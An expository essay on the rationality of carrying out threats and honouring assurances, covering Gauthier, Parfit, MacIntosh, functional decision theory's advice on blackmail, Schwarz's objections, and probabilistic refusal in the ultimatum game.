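Gauthier's imaginary opponent then suggests that it might be rational for the farmer to make herself irrational. She could profit by convincing herself that she ought to return the favour, even though this is false, because a false belief about anything can be useful without becoming true. Gauthier replies that beliefs can be judged by whether they are true, however people arrive at them, but that acts have no such independent standard. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting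 the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it leads to. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

Gauthier applied this view to Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will put $1 million in a woman's bank account at midnight if he believes that she intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is good at judging other people's intentions, and nothing she does in the morning can affect the payment.

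Kavka thought that it couldn't be rational to drink the toxin, since by morning drinking it would gain her nothing and make her ill for a day. Gauthier thought that she should drink it, and that it was "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He asked readers to imagine that she could convince the scholar by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube set to pour the toxin into her mouth at eight. Most people would agree that this was worth doing for $1 million. If she could simply decide to drink it, she would get the same money and sleep better.

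The disagreement is about what the woman should do in the morning if she has a choice, so tying her to the couch doesn't resolve it. Her position is still better than the nuclear leader's, because even if she drinks the toxin, she ends up far better off than if she had never formed the intention.

### The lane

In Gauthier's second farming story, the farmer and her neighbour share a lane to the public road and maintain it together. The neighbour decides to stop helping because he expects her to keep repairing it for her own sake. She threatens to let the lane fall apart if he stops.

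Suppose that a usable lane is worth 6 each to the farmer and her neighbour, and costs 4 to maintain. If they share the work equally, each gets 4. If the farmer does it alone, she gets 2 and her neighbour gets 6. If nobody does it, both get 0. A successful threat would gain her 2 compared with doing the work alone, but if he ignored it, carrying it out would lose her the 2 she could still get by repairing the lane herself.

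Here is what the farmer gets in each story, once her neighbour has made his decision:

| | She never commits herself | She commits herself and follows through | She commits herself and backs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, after he has helped her | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Lane, after he has stopped helping | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In both stories she would do better to back out. But returning her neighbour's help with the harvest still leaves her better off than if she had never given the assurance, while letting the lane fall apart leaves her worse off than if she had never made the threat.

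Gauthier used this comparison as his test. A person who has made a commitment should consider only acts compatible with it, provided she expects to do better that way than if she had made no commitment. If she doesn't, she should go back to choosing whichever act will have the best results from then on. The farmer should therefore help with the harvest and repair the lane.

He admitted this was embarrassing, because he had defended deterrence more than once. He had earlier asked whether it was reasonable to make the threat, given what the agent knew when she made it. He now thought this ignored what she had learned since. When a threat fails, she learns that making it didn't help her. By the time she has to honour an assurance, she has usually learned that giving it did help, because her neighbour has already done what she wanted.

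The nuclear leader fails the new test. Retaliation leaves her at −180, and she would have been at −100 if she had never formed the intention. Since she can work this out beforehand, she can't sincerely intend to retaliate, and an enemy who realizes this will attack. She then loses 100 for certain instead of facing a 5% chance of losing 180.

Some assurances fail too. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 and her neighbour gets 9 if he doesn't help her. If he helps and she returns the favour, he gets 10, while she has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting nothing, which is worth 6.4 to her on average. But if she is unlucky, keeping her word leaves her with 0, less than the 5 she would have had without his help, so by Gauthier's test she should break it. Her neighbour would then get nothing, so helping her is worth only 8 to him on average. Because that is less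 than 9, he doesn't help, and they both miss a bargain they would have preferred.

### From single threats to policies

Gauthier thought his test looked too restrictive because he had applied it to commitments one at a time. People also adopt policies, and a policy may require someone to make threats as well as carry them out. His example was a firm that punishes competitors for cutting their prices. A single act of retaliation may cost the firm more than it will ever recover, even counting the benefit to its reputation. But if the policy is profitable overall, the firm is still better off retaliating than if it had never adopted the policy, so retaliation is rational by Gauthier's test.

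Suppose the owner of a chain of shops has a different rival in each of ten towns. Each rival who cuts prices costs her $3 million, and punishing him costs her another $5 million. Without a policy of retaliation, all ten would cut prices and she would lose $30 million.

| Rivals who hold off because of the policy | Her loss with the policy | Her loss without it | Result of Gauthier's test |
|---|---|---|---|
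| 8 out of 10 | 2 × $8 million = $16 million | $30 million | Passes |
| 6 out of 10 | 4 × $8 million = $32 million | $30 million | Fails |

The policy is worthwhile if it deters at least seven of the rivals. By a similar calculation, a robber who threatens everyone can rationally hurt those who refuse if more than a third of his targets pay. So by Gauthier's test, it can be rational to carry out even a nasty threat if the threatener succeeds often enough overall.

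A policy can also justify the farmer's risky assurance. If she makes ten such bargains and has average luck, she gets 64 in total, even after keeping her word in the two that turn out badly. She would get 50 if she never gave an assurance.

The test limits the threats a policy can include. Suppose the shop owner could threaten a ruinous price war that would cost her $500 million. This frightens her ten rivals so much that each has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of cutting his prices. On average, this policy costs her about $5 million, much less than the $16 million that the milder policy costs when it deters eight rivals. But if a single rival cuts his prices and she carries out the threat, she loses $503 million, whereas without any policy she would have lost at most $30 million.

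Gauthier called this an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on the threatener if it failed. The owner can't rationally carry it out, so she can't sincerely make it or adopt a policy that includes it. He accepted that this conclusion might leave a rational person unable to save herself from a serious misfortune. In his view, no theory can guarantee that a person's choices look best to her both before and after she learns the outcome.

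An observant rival could exploit the test in less dramatic cases. Suppose that six rivals have held off and three have cut their prices and been punished. The policy has saved the owner $18 million and cost her $15 million, so she is $3 million ahead. If the last rival now cuts his prices, punishing him would put her $2 million behind. By Gauthier's test she should leave him alone, and he can predict this if he works out the same totals.

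Near the end of the article, Gauthier suggests that threats "might prove altogether irrational" in a world of fully rational people. A rational target may adopt a policy of resisting threats, and the threatener would then gain nothing and be worse off for carrying them out.

Gauthier didn't develop the suggestion, and it doesn't follow from his test alone. Suppose every robber carries out his threats and would come to a target who pays. The target loses 10 per robber if she pays, and 100 for each robber who still comes if she refuses. By Gauthier's test, a policy of refusing is rational only if it keeps away more than nine robbers in ten. It may do so if robbers can tell what her policy is and care about it, but Gauthier didn't say what happens if they are as committed as she is.

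### Parfit's bombs and coconuts

Derek Parfit criticised Gauthier's view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Gauthier replied several times. Parfit responded to those replies, but not to *Assure and Threaten*, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (finished in 1994, published in 2001). He argued that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

In the case he called Your Fatal Threat, two people live on a desert island, and each can tell what the other really intends. One of them has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats. He hopes to enslave the other islander. She can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats. She reasonably expects this to protect her, and she succeeds in becoming one. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives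 him a coconut.

It was rational for her to become a threat-ignorer, but Parfit thought it absurd to call it rational for her to die over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that dying would be rational, and in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he answered Parfit's objection with the words "We are unmoved".

Gauthier later changed his view, so that a person no longer had to act on a disposition once she knew that acquiring it had made her life worse. The islander could then hand over the coconut. Parfit responded by adding that she would have died some time ago if she hadn't become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because she would have obeyed a fatal order. He also supposed that a rescue party had just landed on the beach, so she would soon be free if she gave up the coconut. Because the disposition has made her life better on the whole, Gauthier's revised view still implies that she should let herself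 be blown up.

This objection also applies to Gauthier's 1994 test, which likewise compares acting on a policy with never having adopted it. The shop owner faces a milder version of the islander's problem. Suppose that nine rivals have held off and the last one cuts his prices. The policy has saved her $27 million, and punishing him would cost $5 million, so she would still be $22 million ahead. By Gauthier's test she should punish him. But she has nobody left to deter, and she keeps the $27 million whether she punishes him or not. It is hard to see why her past success gives her a reason to spend $5 million punishing him.

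Parfit suggested a version of Gauthier's view that avoids this result. In this version, acting on a disposition is rational only while having it still makes one's life better. The islander could then surrender the coconut, but the farmer could also leave for Florida without helping her neighbour, because being trustworthy stopped benefiting her once he had harvested her crops. Gauthier wanted to show that keeping agreements is rational, but he would lose his argument for this in just the cases where it mattered. Parfit thought that talk of commitment made some sense when people had gained from being trustworthy, but he saw little sense in staying loyal to a threat.

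In his other main example, Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Even if the man obeys, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't identify him. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can now see that threats are useless and that the man can't call the police, so he has less reason to kill anyone.

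While drugged, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thought it rational to take the drug, but found it very hard to believe that these acts were rational. Gauthier replied that the crazy behaviour did some good by convincing the robber that the man was immune to threats. Parfit then changed the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The behaviour no longer does any good, but it still comes from a useful disposition, so it would still be rational on Gauthier's view.

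Gauthier had also argued that people would do better if they accepted his account of rationality. Parfit answered that a belief can be useful even if it is false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that acts are rational only when the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, the belief might be worth acquiring, but it would still be false. Gauthier had accepted that a demon could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality.

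In *Assure and Threaten*, however, Gauthier's argument rests on more than the usefulness of a belief. He denied that acts can be rational or irrational apart from the way of deliberating that supports them, whereas Parfit assumed that they can. If Parfit was right, the advantages of being someone who carries out threats don't show that it is rational to carry out one that has failed.

Parfit's answer to the claim that a policy requires certain acts doesn't depend on that assumption. A leader's intention to retaliate protects her country. She retaliates only if that intention has failed to deter an attack, and by then retaliating can't make it work. Parfit regarded the acts that come from a useful disposition as unwelcome side effects. We can accept them as part of a good plan without thinking that they are good in themselves.

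### MacIntosh's change of desires

Duncan MacIntosh had a different complaint. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) criticises Gauthier's defence of deterrence, and the 2013 article extends that criticism to the theory that replaced it. MacIntosh thought neither theory really makes it rational to carry out threats, or even to honour assurances.

Before the harvest, the farmer does best to adopt a way of deliberating that will lead her to return her neighbour's help. But if she judges ways of deliberating by how well they serve her aims, then once he has helped her, she should change back to one that lets her leave for Florida instead. Her neighbour can foresee this, so he won't help her in the first place. MacIntosh called this the reversion problem.

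Gauthier suggested to MacIntosh in correspondence that a person who would change back doesn't have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agreed, but he thought this counted against Gauthier. The farmer still has her original desires, and after the harvest they give her no reason to keep deliberating as she did before it.

He also argued that the 1994 theory has conflicting implications. The nuclear leader can't rationally decide to retaliate, but she might have someone brainwash her into wanting to. By her present standards this would be an excellent idea, since it would reduce her expected loss from 100 to 9. The theory therefore implies both that she should arrange the brainwashing, because of its benefits, and that she shouldn't, because it would lead her to intend something irrational by her present standards.

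MacIntosh's solution was to let rational agents change their desires. He thought it is rational at any moment to do whatever best satisfies the desires one has at that moment. If the leader can best satisfy her present desires by replacing them with a desire to punish an attacker, she should do so. If the enemy attacks anyway, she will want most to retaliate, so she can rationally do it. She will have no reason to change back, because she will judge by her new desires. In the same way, the farmer should come to care more about keeping her word than about saving herself some work.

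Lewis had answered a similar suggestion in a footnote in 1984. If the leader implants in herself a desire to retaliate that clashes with everything else she cares about, retaliating satisfies that desire but doesn't serve her desires as a whole. To make retaliation rational in a fuller sense, she would have to change much more of herself. Kavka described a similar change as corruption, though he thought it might be her duty.

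MacIntosh's solution also turns the leader's threat into a warning by the cost test, because once she really wants revenge, she would prefer to retaliate after an attack. She avoids the problem of the failed threat because she no longer needs to make a threat, and a robber could avoid it the same way by acquiring a taste for cruelty.

### An agent whom others see through

The toxin puzzle and the harvest both involve someone who can read present intentions. If that is all he can do, the woman in the toxin puzzle could sincerely intend at midnight to drink the toxin, change her mind at breakfast, and keep the money. An observer who can also foresee changes of mind wouldn't have paid her. Similarly, an enemy who can forecast what the leader will do after an attack won't be deterred by an intention she will abandon.

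The philosophers could agree about which leaders such an enemy would attack and still disagree about which leaders were rational. But the disagreement has practical consequences for a leader who knows what she believes about rationality. Gauthier held that she can't intend to do something she expects to be irrational. Parfit thought this was often too strong, but allowed that she might have to use drugs or hypnosis to form the intention, and these have their own disadvantages. Someone with Gauthier's earlier beliefs could form it just by deciding to.

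For a leader in the numerical example whom the enemy can see through, the main positions come to this:

| View | How can she deter the attack? | If the enemy attacks anyway, is it rational to retaliate? |
|---|---|---|
| Kavka, Lewis and Parfit | She has to find some way to give herself the intention, even if it makes her worse or less rational | No |
| Gauthier in 1984 | She can decide to retaliate | Yes |
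| Gauthier in 1994 | She can't deter it with this threat | No |
| MacIntosh | She can come to want retaliation | Yes, by her new desires |

Supporters of functional decision theory would have the leader choose a single policy for both the intention and the act, since a good enough predictor responds to what she would actually do. That gives her a reason to carry out her threat only if the enemy's policy depends on hers. If he attacks regardless of what he predicts, she gets −180 with a policy of retaliating and −100 without one.

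## Should the target of a threat refuse if the refusal can be predicted?

Under functional decision theory (FDT), the target of a threat should refuse if the threatener can predict her choice well enough, even though she would lose less by paying once the threat has arrived. Critics accept that people who refuse receive fewer threats, but deny that this gives her any reason to refuse a threat she has already received.

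### The Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusing with a case they call the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his target. He has written a program that will publish it on the internet, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, the only way to stop it is for the target to wire him $1,000 within 24 hours. He wants the money but doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he runs the program only if he predicts that she will pay. His predictions are perfect. She has just received the letter that the program sends when it starts.

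She can't hope that he will back down, because the program has taken the decision out of his hands. With the blackmailer's payoff first, the possible outcomes are:

| | Target's policy is to pay | Target's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| He runs the program | 1,000, −1,000 | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 |
| He doesn't run it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the target reasons that the program is already running and she can't change that. She can lose $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing, so she pays. She also pays under evidential decision theory (EDT), because she already knows that the letter has come, and given that, she expects to lose much less by paying than by refusing. The blackmailer can predict that both kinds of agent will pay, so he sends them letters. Before he made his prediction, both would have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

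An FDT agent considers what would happen if her decision procedure's output on receiving such a letter were to pay or to refuse. If it were to pay, the blackmailer would foresee this, run the program and collect $1,000. If it were to refuse, he would foresee that too and leave her alone. She loses nothing in the second case, so she refuses.

She reasons this way even with the letter in her hand. Yudkowsky and Soares say she uses the letter to identify which situation she is deciding for. She can seem to be ignoring evidence because she doesn't also use it to rule out the possibility that he never sent one. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should allow that if it acted differently, it might also have seen something different.

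*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a forerunner of this case. An AI researcher demands $100 million from an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. If the agent doesn't pay, a computer virus will crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. The researcher releases the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

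A second kind of letter shows how FDT differs from the other two theories, and why its advice to refuse isn't a general preference for stubbornness. In XOR Blackmail, which Levinstein and Soares discuss in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her if and only if either the house is sound and she would pay him $1,000 on getting the letter, or it has termites and she wouldn't pay.

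An EDT agent pays, because people who pay after getting this letter turn out to have no termites. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If one house in a hundred has them, a policy of paying costs the homeowner $990 on average and leaves her chance of having termites at 1%. So EDT agents pay both kinds of blackmailer, FDT agents pay neither, and CDT agents pay only the one who can actually harm them.

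### When the predictor makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. A target who would pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000. A target who would refuse has a 0.09% chance of losing $1,000,000, an average loss of $900. Under FDT, the target should refuse even if she gets the letter.

At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and FDT would tell her to pay. (The paper gives this second rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110.)

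The same comparison works for other threats. Call someone whose policy is to give in a conceder. Suppose that a threatener approaches a conceder with probability *a* and a refuser with probability *b*. He demands *d*, threatens to do harm *h*, and carries out a refused threat with probability *x*. On average, a conceder loses *a·d* and a refuser loses *b·x·h*. Someone choosing a policy in advance therefore does better to refuse when

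*b·x·h* < *a·d*

Suppose a robber demands $10 and threatens to do $100 worth of harm to anyone who refuses. If he approaches 90% of the people who would concede (*a* = 0.9), conceders lose $9 on average. If he approaches a fraction *b* of the people who would refuse, and always carries out his threat, refusers lose 100*b* dollars on average. Refusing is therefore better only if *b* is below 0.09, a tenth of *a*.

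Four robbers who each approach 90% of conceders show how the advice can change:

| Robber | *b* | *x* | Conceder's average loss | Refuser's average loss | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts well | 0.02 | 1 | $9 | $2 | Refuse |
| Predicts poorly | 0.30 | 1 | $9 | $30 | Pay |
| Ignores the target's policy | 0.90 | 1 | $9 | $90 | Pay |
| Ignores the target's policy and usually bluffs | 0.90 | 0.05 | $9 | $4.50 | Refuse |

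The decision theories disagree only about the first robber. Refusing him is the better policy in advance, but it costs the target an extra $90 if he comes. Under all of the theories, she should refuse the bluffer and pay the second and third robbers. Once the bluffer has made his demand, paying costs her $10 and refusing costs her $5 on average. With the second and third robbers, refusing is worse than paying, whether judged before or after the demand.

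A mixture of robbers can also reverse the advice. Suppose that one robber in five approaches 90% of all targets, whatever their policies, and that the other four can tell exactly who would refuse. A refuser then has an 18% chance of being robbed and loses $18 on average, twice as much as a conceder. Refusing is better only if fewer than one robber in ten ignores policies. A target who could tell the two kinds apart would pay the robbers who ignore policies and refuse those who predict them, but then a robber who predicts well would have a reason to pretend to ignore policies.

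Suppose that a predictor is right with probability *r* about both conceders and refusers, threatens exactly those he expects to pay, and always carries out his threats. Then *a* is *r*, *b* is 1 − *r*, and refusing is the better policy when *r* is greater than *h*/(*h* + *d*).

| Case | Demand | Harm | Accuracy above which refusing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market virus | $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
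| Robbery | $10 | $100 | 90.9% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |

Soares and Fallenstein stress that a predictor needn't be perfect for an agent to do worse by following CDT's advice. In one of their examples, an agent's programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. But against a robber with the same accuracy, refusing would be slightly worse than conceding, because a refuser would lose $10 on average and a conceder $9.

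A policy of refusing also protects a target less when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat, because he then has less reason to predict carefully. In the Mechanical Blackmail, the threatener gains $1,000 if the target pays but loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses, so he should run the program only if he is more than 99.9% sure of being paid. The robber gains $10 or loses $5, so he gains on average by threatening anyone who has more than a one-in-three chance of paying.

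### What the prediction is based on

The probabilities *a* and *b* have to describe the same person under two different policies. Statistics about other people can give the wrong answer. Suppose robbers prefer elderly targets, who usually pay, and so approach 90% of conceders and only 5% of refusers. With these figures, the inequality favors refusing. But a robber who goes by age will approach an elderly woman whether or not she would pay, so her *b* is as high as her *a* and she should pay.

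Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction in a case where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smokers get cancer more often, but whether someone has the lesion doesn't depend on their decision about smoking, so an FDT agent who enjoys smoking will smoke. She treats a prediction as depending on her choice only if the predictor has somehow worked out what her decision procedure will do.

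Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that realistic predictors of human choices would rely on statistical patterns. They might examine people and look up their ages or school grades, and they could predict accurately enough for CDT and EDT to give conflicting advice in Newcomb's problem. Neal thinks people facing such a predictor should take both boxes, as CDT recommends. If he is right, and blackmailers predict in the same way, most targets can't deter them just by deciding to refuse.

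Neal thinks that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. If the simulation were conscious, someone looking at the boxes couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one. Her choice might then cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, so under CDT she should take only that box.

This argument is less decisive when applied to blackmail. Suppose the blackmailer simulates his target reading the letter, and the simulated target cares about the real one's money. If she is confident that she will refuse, she can conclude that she is the simulation, because he wouldn't send a real letter to someone who would refuse. Her refusal then prevents the real target from being blackmailed.

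But if she is confident that she will pay, she expects both the simulated target and the real one to read the letter, and she could be either. Refusing would save $1,000 if she is the simulation and cost her an extra $999,000 if she is real. CDT recommends paying unless she is almost certain that she is the simulation. So CDT recommends whichever choice she expects to make.

### Schwarz's objection

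In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains why the FDT paper didn't persuade him. In his example, Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out. If Donald refuses to pay her and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out too and both of them suffer. Donald would rather pay, and Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him.

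Schwarz agrees that Donald would be better off if Stormy knew he would refuse, but denies that this makes it rational for Donald to refuse once she has blackmailed him. He illustrates this with a blackmailer who asks for a single payment of $1 to keep a secret that would ruin the target. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. The target is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't discourage anyone else.

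Schwarz thinks it would be insane for the target not to pay. Once the threat has been made, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The target might have avoided blackmail by being a different kind of person, but Schwarz doesn't see how that is relevant now.

One reader objected that FDT does recommend paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Schwarz agreed, but replied that FDT would still recommend refusing if the blackmailer were reliable enough. Suppose that ruin would cost the target $100,000 and that the blackmailer approaches every conceder but only one refuser in a million. A refuser loses ten cents on average and a conceder loses $1, so FDT recommends refusing. But a refuser who does get blackmailed loses $100,000 when she could have paid $1.

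The robber who predicts well presents the same problem on a smaller scale. He approaches 900 out of 1,000 conceders, who lose $9,000 in total, but only 20 out of 1,000 refusers, who lose $2,000. Schwarz asks about one of those 20 refusers. She would save $90 by paying, and the robber approached her because he mistakenly expected her to pay.

Supporters of FDT reply that she can't make an exception for herself. The other 980 refusers would reason the same way if they met the robber, and he leaves them alone because he can predict that they would refuse. If that reasoning led them to pay, he would approach 900 of them. FDT's supporters therefore think she should compare the results of the two policies, including what happens to people the robber never approaches. The title of MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), in which Soares answers questions about FDT, expresses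 the general idea. If a predictor is perfect, a decision to refuse is inconsistent with receiving the threat.

Another reply, which a reader quoted to Schwarz, is that the target doesn't know whether she is real. She might be a hypothetical person the blackmailer is thinking about, and if she refuses, she is probably hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He thought he could see the point of the argument but didn't agree that it was relevant to rational choice.

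Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that an FDT agent is deluded about what she controls. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent can take only one action, but she imagines taking others in order to choose. They think an FDT agent does much the same when she imagines her decision procedure giving a different answer.

The two sides can't settle the matter by checking which agents do better, because they disagree about what to compare. Schwarz compares people who have received the same threat, and among them those who pay do better. Yudkowsky and Soares also count the threats people never receive, and then refusers do better when the inequality holds. They limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem. Schwarz replies that, by a causal theorist's standard, the outcome also depends on the blackmailer's prediction, which she can't control.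 Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't have a precise definition of fairness.

FDT also needs a way to work out what would be true if a fixed procedure gave a different answer from the one it gives. Schwarz complains that the paper doesn't supply one, and Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that the theory is incomplete without it. This gap makes *b* hard to estimate in ordinary cases. If a robber has only a rough idea of how a woman thinks, it isn't clear how much his prediction would have changed had she reasoned differently.

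Schwarz suggests that pride could also discourage blackmailers. If Donald would rather ruin himself and Stormy than give in, refusing would be the right choice under CDT, and Stormy would leave him alone. In the Mechanical Blackmail problem, the target would have to hate giving in as much as losing $999,000. One of Schwarz's readers objected that this changes a person's goals to correct a bad strategy. Pride can also do harm, since a proud person may refuse a robber who ignores her policy, whereas an FDT agent would pay him.

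Schwarz and the supporters of FDT can agree about when it would be useful to become a refuser. Their disagreement resembles Parfit's dispute with Gauthier over whether it is rational to act on a useful disposition. The disagreement matters in practice when the target first thinks about blackmail after the prediction. Suppose the blackmailer predicts her choice on Monday, and she hears about his scheme on Tuesday, before receiving a letter. According to CDT, she gains nothing by binding herself on Tuesday, because that can't change Monday's prediction. Under FDT, she should still refuse if he was good enough at predicting what she would decide.

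### Iran and "never give in"

People sometimes summarise FDT's advice as "never give in to threats". In 2026, during a war between Iran and the United States and Israel, a post called *iran and fdt* appeared on the internet forum LessWrong. It describes Iran as the closest real example of a country that follows this advice. It argues that the results have been very bad, and gives three reasons.

First, a policy of refusing deters only an opponent who takes it into account. The US presidency changes hands every four or eight years, and each new administration may persuade itself that Iran will give way. So Iran's past refusals lose some of their deterrent effect, and *b* stays high. When deterrence fails, *h* is high too. According to the post, decades of sanctions and bombing have devastated the economy and driven many of the country's richest and best-educated citizens abroad.

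The second reason is that, according to the post, Iran's policy grew out of revolutionary ideology and the memory of the 1953 coup rather than a calculation of its advantages, and Iran's leaders would risk losing power if they appeared to submit. These motives alone wouldn't make the policy less effective, since a predictor needs to know only that the leaders will refuse. But a government that can't give in also can't change its policy when refusing does too much harm. The post adds that such stubbornness makes Iran look more dangerous and invites other countries to interfere in its politics.

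The third reason is that Iran's opponents have real interests in limiting its nuclear programme and its support for armed groups in the region. If they would attack the nuclear programme even with no hope that Iran would give in, their demand is at least partly a warning. A policy of refusing doesn't remove their reason to attack, and both sides may do better with a compromise.

The post estimates that Iran is decades behind where it would be if it had hired lobbyists and appeared harmless while it built up its strength. That is a guess about what would have happened. We can see the harm Iran has suffered, but not how many threats other countries decided not to make.

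Iran does not always refuse to bargain, either. Chatham House's *Iran’s calculus* describes an August 2026 debate in Tehran that was more about what should happen before talks with the United States began than about whether to negotiate. In April, President Trump had accepted a two-week ceasefire on condition that the Strait of Hormuz was opened, as Anderson, Byman and colleagues (2026) discussed in *Rational Security*.

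A reader commenting on *iran and fdt* asks people to stop claiming that FDT recommends never giving in to threats. The reader argues that FDT recommends refusing only when the threatener can simulate the target well enough and acts on the result, which almost never happens. The reader traces the unconditional rule to the fictional world of dath ilan in *planecrash*.

The comment is right that the threatener's behaviour has to depend on what the target would do. But how well he must predict her depends on the stakes. If his predictions are right 70% of the time, refusing is the better policy in the stock-market case but not in the robbery. Refusing is easiest to justify when the demand is nearly as large as the harm, because the target then loses little more by refusing than by giving in, and she gains much if her policy deters even a few threateners.

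## How should a responder treat an unfair split?

In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses $1 out of $10 loses only that dollar, whereas someone who refuses a robber may lose ten times what the robber demanded. Because the responder risks much less, refusing can be worthwhile even if the proposer is a fairly poor predictor.

Under CDT, the responder accepts the dollar, because refusing would leave her with nothing. Under EDT, she accepts it too, because she has already seen the offer and refusing it would give her no new evidence about how generous the proposer had been. Under FDT, she also considers how the offers she receives would depend on whether her decision procedure accepts $1.

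Suppose the proposer foresees the responder's policy with probability *r* and otherwise offers $1. If she accepts anything, she gets $1 either way. If she refuses everything below $5, she gets $5 when he foresees this and nothing when he doesn't, which averages 5*r* dollars. Refusing is the better policy if *r* is above 20%, whereas in the robbery the predictor had to be right more than 90.9% of the time. If the proposer can't predict her policy at all, FDT agrees with the other two theories that she should take the dollar.

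The same calculation also seems to justify greed. A policy of refusing everything below $9 would earn her 9*r* if the proposer treats her policy as fixed, as a CDT proposer does. But a proposer who reasons as she does may decide never to reward such a policy, and then both get nothing.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes a related gap in the theory. An opponent could simulate an agent's choice of policy and cause a disaster in response to every policy except unconditional surrender. An agent following the formula as written so far would then surrender. Yudkowsky's rule for unfair splits is an informal proposal that nobody has derived from FDT.

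### Refusing some of the time

If a responder accepts every offer, a proposer who knows this will offer her as little as he can. If she refuses everything below $5, she and the proposer can lose the whole $10 over a trivial disagreement. In Arbital's example, one of them thinks $5 is fair and the other thinks $4.99 is.

Yudkowsky's rule is to accept unfair offers often enough to save most deals, but not often enough for the proposer to profit from making them. Let *F* be the proposer's fair share and *K* the amount he would keep. The responder accepts with a probability slightly below *F*/*K*. On average the proposer then gets slightly less than *K* × *F*/*K*, which is *F*, the amount he could have had by making a fair offer. (How to decide what is fair is a separate problem. Here, *F* is $5.)

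If he offers $4, he would keep $6, so she accepts slightly less than five times in six. To make "slightly less" precise, Arbital suggests the formula

*p* = (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01

where *q* is the offer and *p* the probability of accepting it. Because the exponent is a little above 1, the proposer's average payoff falls as his offer gets worse.

The table compares this rule with two others. Under one, the responder refuses any offer below $5. Under the other, her chance of accepting is proportional to the offer, so she has a 40% chance of accepting $4 out of $10. The last three columns show average payoffs in dollars, with the proposer's first.

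| Offer | Chance of acceptance under Yudkowsky's rule | Yudkowsky's rule | Refuse below $5 | Accept in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 5.00, 5.00 | 5.00, 5.00 | 2.50, 2.50 |
| $4 | 83.2% | 4.99, 3.33 | 0, 0 | 2.40, 1.60 |
| $2 | 62.2% | 4.98, 1.24 | 0, 0 | 1.60, 0.40 |
| $1 | 55.2% | 4.97, 0.55 | 0, 0 | 0.90, 0.10 |

The proposer does best by offering $5 under all three rules. But a responder whose chance of accepting is proportional to the offer turns down half of all fair offers. Even if she always accepted fair offers, she would still refuse $4 three times in five, although refusing it about one time in six is enough to make it no more profitable than offering $5.

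A responder might try to get more than $5 by changing how often she accepts each offer. One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post about Yudkowsky's rule, asked why the responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of her share. The proposer's best reply would be to offer her two thirds of the money, or $6.67. She would accept that four times in nine, so she would average $2.96 and he would average $1.48. Both would do better with an even split that she always accepted, which would give them $5 each.

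A responder who randomises needs the proposer to know her odds of refusing and to believe that she will abide by the result, whereas poker players randomise to keep their opponents guessing. Schelling pointed out that when two sides also have interests in common, each often wants the other to anticipate its strategy correctly. But under CDT, if the responder rolls a die and the result is to refuse $4, she should ignore the die and take the money. A proposer who expects this will offer her less than $5.

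*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes its author's use of the method in a pay review at a financial technology company. The boss learned in advance that the author would certainly stay after a top rating, but would stay with a probability of 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the author rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, which meant staying. The boss didn't watch the roll and turned down an offer of cryptographic proof. The author ran a risk analytics team, and a reader warned that in most other jobs colleagues would see the method as a nasty trick.

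### How large should the penalty be?

Another reader of the post objected that a rational proposer would offer $5 to someone who simply refused anything less, so the odds add nothing. They might even encourage an optimist to make a low offer and hope to get lucky. The rule indeed gives the proposer no better incentive than flat refusal does. It does better only when he offers $4 anyway, perhaps by honest mistake.

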